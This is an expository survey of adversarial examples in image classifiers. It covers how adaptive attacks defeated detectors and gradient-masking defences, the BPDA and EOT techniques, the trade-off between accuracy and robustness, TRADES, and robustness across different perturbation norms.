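Suppose the highest ordinary logit is 10. A detector score of 0.2 gives the extra class a logit of 12, so the merged classifier picks that class, while a score of −0.2 gives it a logit of 8, so the classifier picks an ordinary class and the image passes as natural. The attacker can run the usual attack on the merged classifier and target any ordinary class.

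The attack worked on every image against a detector that had caught 98% of examples on MNIST, and the average change to an image grew only from 2.05 to 2.31. Against the detector that read the inner layers, the change grew from 0.169 to 0.227 and was still invisible. The attacker hardly needed to know the parameters either. In one MNIST test, the attacker trained a copy of a defended network on separate data, and 98% of the examples made on the copy fooled the original.

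Some detectors relied on quirks of the dataset. One method used the unusual values that adversarial digits had in the last principal components, the directions in which natural images vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced these values to the black border around MNIST digits, where natural digits almost never have grey pixels but ordinary attacks add them. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the border unchanged. The difference also disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

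The method hardest to evade on MNIST compares an image's internal representation with those of training images of the same class. Evading it took an average change of 3.81, enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10, however, 80% of adversarial examples scored as more typical of their class than the originals did.

One detection method, based on randomness, nearly withstood attack. It switches off random parts of the network and rejects images on which the answers vary. The first adaptive attack used the merged classifier, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. An evaluator who stopped there would have wrongly reported a robust defence. Carlini and Wagner found that the variation score had the same scale problem as cross-entropy, and they needed a different loss to defeat the detector.

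Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against the fully informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

### Combining weak defences

Combining several weak defences does not necessarily make a strong one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations and broke all of them.

The first, feature squeezing, runs the classifier on the original image, a version with fewer colour levels and a smoothed version, and rejects the image if the outputs differ too much. Reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few, so each should stop attacks that the other misses. On MNIST, the average change needed for a successful attack was 1.38 without a defence, 3.86 with colour reduction alone and 4.76 with the full detector. On CIFAR-10, it appeared to be 0.945 with colour reduction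 alone, but was only 0.601 with the full detector. An image that evades the full detector must also fool the classifier after colour reduction, so the attack on colour reduction alone had probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

The second combination used many classifiers, each specialised in some of the digits, and raised the change needed to fool it on MNIST by 81%. The third combined three of the detectors from Carlini and Wagner's study and rejected an image if any of them flagged it as adversarial. This raised the change needed on CIFAR-10 from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small for people to see.

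Transfer between detectors partly explains the weak result. Adversarial examples made to evade one of the three detectors also evaded another 96% of the time, though examples made to evade that second detector evaded the first only 21% of the time. If weak defences miss mostly the same examples, combining them will not catch those examples.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

Colour reduction was an additional problem for He and colleagues because rounding has a gradient of zero. They ran the attack on a classifier without the rounding and checked after each step whether the rounded image happened to fool the defended classifier. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner published a more systematic answer in 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They use "obfuscated gradients" to mean gradient masking that results from a defence's design, rather than masking that a network learns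 in training, as Kurakin's ImageNet network did. They distinguish three forms of obfuscated gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Rounding causes them, as do other operations without a useful slope and calculations that are numerically unstable.

Stochastic gradients arise when a defence makes random choices while the classifier runs, such as how to resize the image or which units in the network to switch off. A gradient computed for one set of choices can be wrong for the next.

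Exploding or vanishing gradients appear when a defence runs a network many times in a loop, each time on the previous output. The gradient through the loop is a product of many factors, so it easily becomes enormous or close to zero.

### Backward-pass approximation

Many defences that shatter gradients first pass the image through a cleaning step $g$ and then classify the result with an ordinary network $f$. Since the cleaned image should look like the original, $g(x) \approx x$, and the attacker can treat the slope of $g$ as 1. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) does this as follows:

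1. Compute $g(x)$ exactly, then the loss of $f$ on it. This is the forward pass.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the cleaned image $g(x)$.
3. Use that gradient as if it were the gradient with respect to $x$. This is the altered backward pass.
4. Take a small step, return to the budget and repeat.

If the blocked operation does not resemble the identity, the attacker uses the slope of a smooth function that approximates the operation in the backward pass and keeps the real operation in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both passes, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely.

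A small example shows the effect. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, and a defence rounds each one to the nearest tenth. The score is

$$s = 4\,g(x_1) - 3\,g(x_2) - 0.3,$$

and a positive score means class A. The input (0.48, 0.52) rounds to (0.5, 0.5), so $s = 0.2$ and the answer is A. If $x_1$ moves from 0.48 to 0.481, it still rounds to 0.5 and the score stays the same. The slope of $g$ is therefore zero, the gradient of $s$ is (0, 0), and PGD does not move.

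With the identity on the backward pass, the gradient becomes (4, −3), so the attacker lowers the score by reducing $x_1$ and raising $x_2$. A first step of 0.02 gives (0.46, 0.54), which still rounds to (0.5, 0.5) and leaves the score at 0.2. A second step gives (0.44, 0.56), which rounds to (0.4, 0.6). This lowers the score to $1.6 - 1.8 - 0.3 = -0.5$ and changes the answer to B. The defended model therefore already had an adversarial example within 0.04 of the original. BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because a single step can be useless or slightly wrong.

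### Averaging over randomness

For random defences, the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and other colleagues had introduced in 2017. The idea is to attack the average behaviour of the defence. If $t$ is a random transformation of the image, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big],$$

so the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients. At each step the attack does the following:

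1. Draw several random transformations, or run the random network several times.
2. Compute the gradient with respect to the original image for each draw.
3. Average the gradients and step in the direction of the average.

Ten draws per step were enough to break a defence that switches off random units. If a defence is both random and impossible to differentiate, the attacker can use BPDA within each draw.

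A third technique deals with loops that push an image towards a set of natural-looking images. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ produces only images already in that set, and searches over $z$. A perfect loop would leave such an image unchanged, so the attacker does not need to compute a gradient through the loop.

### The nine defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues applied these methods to nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose papers that reported robustness to white-box attacks but did not prove it. Seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the threat model each paper had set.

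| Defence | Dataset | Gradient problem | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered, partly random | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | none (a detector) | 5% |
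| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | single-step test only | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing | over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | None found | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None found | 16% | 15% |

Most of the CIFAR-10 figures use an L∞ budget of about 8/255; cascade adversarial training has half of that.

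Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers hoped to break up the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, but it mainly blocked the gradient. BPDA, using a smooth version of the encoding, removed all the protection.

The designers of random resizing had tested it against an attack that covered a small fixed group of resizing patterns, and dismissed an attack covering many more as computationally impossible. EOT did not need to try every pattern. It made the classifier output the attacker's chosen wrong class for every image, even when an attack had to work in ten runs out of ten to count as successful.

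PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, to replace the input with a similar but more natural image. Both methods rely on the assumption that adversarial examples lie outside the set of natural-looking images. Athalye and colleagues showed that this was false for Defense-GAN by finding adversarial digits among the generator's own outputs. A perfect version of the defence would have let all of these digits through. The actual defence worked as well as it did partly because its search for the nearest natural image was inaccurate and replaced them with different images.

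### Why adversarial training held

The many-step attacks succeeded against the PGD-trained network on part of the test set but did not push its accuracy below the figure Mądry and colleagues had published. Mądry's group had already run the checks that reveal masked gradients.

PGD training probably withstood these attacks because it adds no component that blocks the gradient, and its training attack takes many steps from random starts, so the network can't easily lower its loss by distorting a single gradient. The thermometer results support this explanation. Adversarial training with the encoding used a special attack that handled the encoding poorly. This weaker training attack left the network less robust, with 30% accuracy under attack compared with 47% for the same training without the encoding. Adding PixelDefend to a PGD-trained network neither reduced nor improved its robustness.

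### Warning signs

A defender can often notice masked gradients without inventing a new attack. *Obfuscated Gradients* lists five signs, each of which is a result that a properly working attack should not produce:

- A single-step attack beats an iterated one. More steps give an attack more chances to correct its direction, so the iterated attack is probably stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. An attacker with full knowledge can always run the black-box attack too, so a worse result means that the gradient is misleading. Examples from another network reduced the adversarially trained thermometer network to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack left 80%.
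- An attack without any budget fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so a search that still fails is broken. The designers' own unlimited attack on Defense-GAN fooled the strongest version less than 5% of the time.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none. Random changes are a very poor attack, so a working gradient should beat even 100,000 of them.
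- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change allowed under the smaller budget is still allowed, along with many more, so a flat curve suggests that the attack cannot use the extra room.

The signs prove that an attack is weak, but an attack that shows none of them may still be weak. According to the paper, the signs may not cover every case.

### Logit pairing and the 2019 guidelines

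A defence can also mislead evaluators without rounding, randomness or loops. In 2018 Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing, which adds a penalty to adversarial training when the logits for an image differ from those for its altered version. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under a targeted PGD attack with a budget of 16/255, where earlier defences had almost none. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran PGD for more steps and reduced the accuracy to 0.6%. The penalty had made the loss around the images bumpier, so the attack needed more steps to succeed.

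In 2019, Carlini and colleagues drew on such failures to write the guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They call for adaptive attacks under a precise threat model, and they ask designers to release the code and trained networks so that others can try to break the defence. They also recommend running an attack until further steps make no difference, which would have exposed the weakness of logit pairing. Their other recommendations include attacks that use no gradients, transfer attacks from undefended networks, and a plot of accuracy against the perturbation budget that continues until accuracy reaches zero.

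They also recommend counting an image as safe only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, as Athalye and colleagues had advised the year before. If two attacks each cause errors on 40% of images, with no overlap, only 20% of images survive both, so the designer should report a robust accuracy of 20% rather than 60%. Designers still tended to stop their adaptive tests too early, and Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in 2020.

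## 2018–2019: The cost of robustness in accuracy and data

PGD training withstood the attacks that defeated other defenses, but it made networks less accurate on unmodified images. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network lost about eight percentage points. Researchers could hope to remove this loss if it came from too little data, a small network or poor training, but no method would remove it if it came from the images themselves.

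In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy at several perturbation budgets. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 92.2% of unaltered images correctly. The table gives the results for networks trained and tested with the same L∞ budget.

| Budget | Clean accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy after adversarial training | Robust accuracy of the ordinary network |
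|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.6% | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| 4/255 | 86.5% | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| 8/255 | 79.6% | 41.9% | 0.0% |

Training on half altered and half unaltered images, as Kurakin had done, only shifted the balance between clean and robust accuracy. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, clean accuracy was 84.7% and robust accuracy was 37.6%.

The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depends on the amount of training data. With few training examples, particularly on MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, probably because the altered images worked as extra training data. The improvement shrank as the training set grew, and eventually adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

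### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues explained the loss of accuracy with an artificial task in which it is unavoidable. Each example has a label $y$ of −1 or +1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 900, each drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $0.1y$, which is slightly on the label's side of zero.

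A single weak feature has the correct sign only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has mean $0.1y$, but its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{900}$, or about 0.033. The mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is correct about 99.9% of the time, more often than that of the strong feature.

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.2 can subtract $0.2y$ from every weak feature. Their mean becomes $-0.1y$, the same as in the other class, and their average now predicts the label correctly about 0.1% of the time. The same budget can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.8 or from −1 to −0.8, so its sign is still correct 95% of the time.

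Combining the two kinds of feature does not help. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, a classifier must overrule the strong feature in some of the 5% of cases where it is wrong, and the only clue is that the weak features disagree with it. The attacker can create the same disagreement in the 95% of cases where the strong feature is right. Suppose the classifier follows the weak features in a share $q$ of disagreements. Treating their average as always correct on unaltered inputs,

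$$\text{clean accuracy} = 0.95 + 0.05\,q, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} = 0.95\,(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.8$, clean accuracy is 99% and robust accuracy is 19%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in general, if the strong feature is correct with probability $p$ and a classifier's clean error is at most $\delta$, its robust accuracy is at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$, which is $19\delta$ here. More data cannot change this, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

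When a linear classifier is trained on this task in the ordinary way, it uses all the weak features because each one helps a little. Adversarial training sets their weights to zero, because a weak feature with weight $w$ adds only $0.1w$ to the correct class's score on average, while the attacker can subtract $0.2w$ by changing that feature.

The conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on the attacker's budget. At a budget of 0.05, the average of the weak features would still be correct about 93% of the time under attack, nearly as often as the strong feature. The task is therefore a good model of photographs only if they contain many useful patterns that an attacker can reverse within the budget. One objection is that people seem to be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people score below networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because networks use brittle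 patterns that people ignore.

### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such patterns in real images. They call a feature non-robust if it predicts the label well but a small change can reverse it. In their best-known experiment, they trained a network on images that look mislabelled to a person:

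1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a class at random, such as "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

Since the new labels are random, only the small change made by the attack gives information about an image's label, not what a person sees in the image. The new network still learned to classify unaltered images well, which it could only have done if the attack had added patterns that also occur in real cats.

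Ilyas and colleagues also built a dataset that kept only robust features. A network trained on it without adversarial examples was still somewhat robust to attacks. This supports the idea that vulnerability depends partly on which features the training data contain.

Adversarially trained networks seem to use different features from ordinary ones. Tsipras and colleagues found that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other visible structures, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. When a very large perturbation fools an adversarially trained network, the altered image often looks like the wrong class to a person as well.

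The relabelling experiment does not show that all adversarial examples work this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's parameters instead of useful patterns in the data. The relabelled training set could contain many of these bugs, and the new network could still learn from the other examples.

The experiment also leaves open whether non-robust features are related to what people see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts of visible features, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, because generally useful features should be enough to learn good representations of images, not just to predict the labels of one dataset.

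### How much data robustness needs

Unlimited data would not help in the task with 900 weak features. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studied a different task, in which an accurate and robust classifier exists but takes more examples to find than one that is only accurate.

Their two classes are round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, centred on $\theta$ and $-\theta$. The length of $\theta$ is about $\sqrt d$, so each coordinate has a typical size of 1. The standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise in each coordinate is proportional to $d^{1/4}$, with a constant small enough that a classifier built from one labelled example has an error rate of at most 1%. The attacker has an L∞ budget of $\epsilon$. For budgets up to ¼ that are not too small, averaging

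$$n \ge c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt d$$

examples is enough for a robust error rate of at most 1%, where $c$ is a constant. The main theorem gives a nearly matching lower limit. With fewer than about $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, and $\theta$ itself drawn at random, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error rate of almost one half. This holds for any network design and any amount of computing power.

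The reason is that noise in the learned weights helps the attacker. Suppose $d = 3072$, as in a CIFAR-10 image, every coordinate of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma = 4.5$. A classifier that uses one example as its weights is more than 99% accurate on unaltered inputs, because the errors in its thousands of weights mostly cancel. They no longer cancel when an attacker chooses each change according to the sign of the corresponding weight. If the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.25, accuracy falls to roughly 60%. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights and raises accuracy under this attack above 99%.

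The gap is small in this example, but it grows with the square root of the dimension. Schmidt and colleagues proved that the gap disappears when each feature has only two possible values and the classifier first rounds its inputs. This fits the results on MNIST, where adding thresholds to a network greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness, though thresholds made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

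Their experiments on photographs are consistent with the theory but do not prove that it applies to photographs. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. On SVHN, a dataset with more than 600,000 images of house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

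### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned the trade-off into a setting that a designer can choose. Their method, TRADES, starts by splitting the robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to change the answer within the perturbation budget.

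Reducing a classifier's natural error, its error without an attacker, can increase its robust error, its error under attack. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct class alternates in stripes as wide as the largest change an attacker can make. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can move every input into a neighboring stripe and change the answer, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50%.

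Training needs a smooth objective, because the number of errors usually stays the same when the parameters change slightly. Suppose there are two classes, labeled $y = \pm 1$, and the classifier predicts the sign of a score $f(x)$. The prediction is wrong when $f(x)y \le 0$. Let $\phi$ be a smooth penalty that decreases as its input rises and is at least 1 when its input is zero or negative. Then the average of $\phi(f(x)y)$ is an upper bound on the natural error.

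If the answer on $x$ is right, $f(x)$ has the same sign as the label. An attack then succeeds when the altered input $x'$ gets a score of the opposite sign, so that $f(x)f(x') \le 0$. The second bound therefore does not need the label, and the objective becomes

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(x)y\big) + \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues derived a more exact bound and proved that no tighter one holds for every distribution and classifier. They use this simpler form in training and rely on $\lambda$ to make up for the difference.

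For several classes, the usual version replaces the first penalty with cross-entropy and the second with a divergence $D$, which measures how much the network's class probabilities $p_\theta$ change under attack:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} D\big(p_\theta(x),\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

The weight $\beta$ corresponds to $1/\lambda$. A small $\beta$ favours correct predictions on unaltered images, while a large one favours predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are correct. If a network assigns a probability of 10% to each of ten classes for every image, the second term is zero and only the first term, which is $\ln 10$ or about 2.3, penalizes it. If $\beta$ is too large, training can end up close to this useless solution. Standard PGD training has no such weight because it trains the network directly on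 altered images with their correct labels.

TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which drew about 2,000 submissions. Zhang and colleagues also reported a robust accuracy of about 57% on CIFAR-10, compared with at most 47% for the defences that Athalye's group had tested. That advantage has mostly disappeared in later comparisons. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained the same wide network with TRADES and with PGD training, saved each version at its most robust point during training, and tested both with AutoAttack. TRADES had slightly higher robust accuracy than PGD training (51.9% versus 51.0%) but lower clean accuracy (85.4% versus 87.5%).

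### Is the trade-off inherent?

The striped example assumes that the classes lie very close together, which is not true of photographs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues argue that images of different classes in common datasets are further apart than twice the attack budget. At a budget of 8/255, two CIFAR-10 images would be too close only if all 3,072 of their values differed by at most 16 steps. When classes are this far apart, a classifier exists that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on these images, which suggests that the trade-off comes from the training methods.

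However, separation between classes in a finite dataset cannot rule out an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness. Samples from the task with 900 weak features would also be separated, since two examples from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 0.4, twice the budget, in at least one feature. Yet no classifier for that task is both highly accurate and robust on new examples. A classifier that is perfect on the available images may also do badly on new ones.

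In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan and colleagues made a stronger case that limited data causes the tradeoff. They studied linear regression problems in which one solution has no error on either clean or altered inputs. They showed that adding altered examples with correct labels can still increase clean error when data are limited. Their remedy, robust self-training, uses an ordinary network's predictions to label unlabelled images. A second network then trains on the original and newly labelled images, with a robustness penalty such as the one in TRADES. The ordinary network's labels help the second network stay accurate on clean inputs.

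Wang and colleagues proved a similar result for Schmidt's Gaussian task, showing that a number of unlabelled examples proportional to $\sqrt d$ can close the gap between clean and robust error. Neither result shows that unlabelled images would remove the whole loss in accuracy on photographs. Training with extra data has since become common and has made networks much more robust.

Bubeck and Sellke proposed a different limit in 2021, the size of the network. Their law of robustness concerns the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a function's output can change as its input changes. If the constant is small, small changes to an input have little effect. According to the summary of the law in *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026), fitting $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions with a small Lipschitz constant requires far more than $nd$ parameters. Fitting them without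 this condition takes far fewer. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million.

This figure is only a rough guide, because the law assumes a particular kind of distribution and real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. The law's condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so a large network can still be fragile. The law concerns a smooth fit to the training data, which does not guarantee robustness on new inputs.

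Bubeck and Sellke left that last connection as an open problem, which More and colleagues took up. They consider a function with Lipschitz constant $L$, a mean squared training error of $\hat R$, and an attacker who can move an input by a distance $\rho$. If $\sigma^2$ is the part of the labels' variance that no function of the input can predict, then

$$\text{robust test error} - \text{robust training error} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{\hat R} + L\rho\big)^2 .$$

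With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $\hat R = 0.04$ and $L\rho = 0.1$, the difference is at least $0.25 - 0.3^2 = 0.16$. A smooth function that has memorized label noise can therefore appear robust on its training data but be much worse on new data.

More and colleagues also derived a lower bound on $L$ that grows like $n^{1/d}$, the same rate as in earlier work on smooth fitting. The bound has little practical meaning for images, because with 3,072 dimensions, a thousand times more data would raise it by about 0.2%.

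Some of the loss does come from the training method. Wang and colleagues identified CIFAR-10 images that an attacker could make the network misclassify with changes a tenth of the usual size. Training with smaller changes to these images barely affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy, but doing the same with the other images reduced robustness considerably. Their full method, which also adds a consistency penalty, slightly raised an 18-layer network's clean accuracy, from 82.9% to 83.7%, and its robust accuracy, from 46.7% to 47.9%.

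### The size of the cost in 2026

Papers on defences usually compare a new robust model with earlier robust models, so readers cannot easily see how much clean accuracy the defence loses. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with published results for undefended models. The table gives the mean loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. "Matched" means that the undefended model has the same or a similar design, and "exact matches" includes only pairs with the same design.

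| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Loss, matched | Loss, exact matches | Loss against the best undefended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) | 12.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) | 17.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) | 29.5 |

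The matched losses are the better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best undefended models often have newer designs or far more training data. The matched comparisons are still not controlled experiments, because the undefended results come from different papers and training methods, and about a quarter of the robust models in the largest group used extra data. Newer robust models also tend to do better than these averages. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, the latest year covered.

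A larger problem is that 94 of the 184 matched models are matched only to a proxy, a related network whose undefended accuracy is known. For example, Bunzel compares a 70-layer wide network on CIFAR-10 with a smaller 40-layer one that reached 95.34%. The larger network would probably exceed that without a defence, so the comparison may understate the accuracy loss.

On CIFAR-100, the proxies seem to have the opposite effect. The most robust model there has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies an undefended accuracy of 95.34%, exactly the proxy's figure for CIFAR-10. The typical matched network on CIFAR-100 reaches only 80.75%, so the CIFAR-10 figure was probably copied to the wrong dataset. If so, the mean loss of 17.5 points is too high, and the 14.0 points from exact matches is more reliable, despite covering only ten models.

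## From 2019: Attacks of a kind the model was not trained on

Most of the robust accuracies so far were measured against attacks bounded in the same norm as in training. PGD training under an L∞ bound teaches a network to withstand small changes spread over the whole image. An attacker who changes a few pixels by a large amount, or rotates the image, produces inputs unlike any in training, and the network often misclassifies them.

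### Why one norm does not cover another

Besides L∞ and L2, researchers often use the L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$. The table shows the changes that the usual budgets allow to the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, measured in steps of 1/255.

| Budget | Largest change to a single value | Change per value if spread evenly | Greatest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
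| L∞, 8/255 | 8 steps | 8 steps | 1.74 |
| L2, 0.5 | 127 steps | 2.3 steps | 0.5 |
| L1, 12 | 255 steps | 1 step | 3.46 |

Changing each of an image's 3072 values by the L∞ limit of 8/255 gives an L2 length of $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker can spend that whole L2 budget on a single value, changing it by about 16 times the L∞ limit. Neither set of allowed changes contains the other, so robustness to one does not guarantee robustness to changes that are only in the other.

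For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the two extreme norms pull in opposite directions. The most that an attacker can change the score is

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| \;\text{ under an L∞ budget}, \qquad \epsilon \max_i |w_i| \;\text{ under an L1 budget.}$$

Suppose one classifier has a single weight of 1 and another has 100 weights of 0.1. An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 can shift the first classifier's score by up to 0.1 and the second's by up to 1. An L1 attack with a budget of 1 can shift the first by up to 1 and the second by up to 0.1. Training against L∞ attacks therefore favours a few large weights, while training against L1 attacks favours many small ones. An L2 attack can shift both scores equally.

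### Early attacks outside the budget

Mądry's group limited attackers in its public MNIST challenge to an L∞ budget of 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit. They used the elastic-net attack, which adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective so that the attack concentrates its changes on fewer pixels:

$$\text{minimise } c \cdot f(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 .$$

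They computed the examples on three undefended networks and tested them on the defended one. The attack fooled it on 94.5% of 1,000 digits, with changes that had an average L1 length of 34. PGD fooled it on 99.9%, but its changes averaged 271 and covered the digits in visible noise.

A length of 34 is still large for MNIST, where later tests usually allow 10. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, confirmed the weakness at smaller budgets. Their L∞-trained MNIST network was only 11.3% accurate under an L2 budget of 2. Raising the L∞ budget in training does not solve the problem. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network at 0.4 instead of 0.3, it classified 11.35% of digits correctly with or without an attack, about what a network gets by always giving the same answer.

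In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested attacks that were not limited by a pixel norm. The attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its width and height, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. They tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift per image and counted the image as safe only if the network classified all of them correctly. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results.

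| Training | Unaltered images | Random rotation and shift | Worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| PGD, L∞ | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| Worst of ten random rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |

L∞ training barely improved accuracy under the worst rotation and shift on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it lowered that accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. Combining L∞ changes with rotation reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

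The best of the four methods is adversarial training that tries ten random transformations of each training image and trains on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training. Gradients are little use for finding harmful transformations. Ten random guesses reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 20.1%, while 200 gradient steps reduced it only to 62.7%. The attacker controls only three numbers, the angle and two shifts, and the loss has many poor local maxima as they vary. Mądry's conjecture that PGD is a universal first-order attack therefore does not extend to rotations.

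### When two kinds of robustness exclude each other

Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to one kind of attack can rule out robustness to another. They used the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, which has one strong feature that equals the label $y$ 95% of the time and many weak features, for example 900, with a mean of $0.1y$. One attack can change the input by up to 0.2 in the L∞ norm, and the other by up to 2 in the L1 norm.

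If the label is +1, the L∞ attacker can subtract 0.2 from every weak feature. Their mean becomes −0.1, and the strong feature is still +1 in 95% of cases. If the label is −1, the weak features already have a mean of −0.1, and the L1 attacker can spend the whole budget on reversing the strong feature, which is then also +1 in 95% of cases. The two attacks produce inputs with exactly the same distribution but opposite labels. A classifier that is right about one group more often is wrong about the other just as much more often, and the same holds with the labels swapped. For every classifier $f$,

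$$\tfrac12\big(R_{\infty}(f) + R_{1}(f)\big) \ge \tfrac12 ,$$

where $R_\infty$ and $R_1$ are the error rates under the two attacks. No classifier does better on average than one that ignores its input.

A similar result holds for L∞ changes and rotations. If the features form a grid, an attacker who can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions makes it hard to find among the weak ones. The average error is then at least one half minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give $N = 49$.

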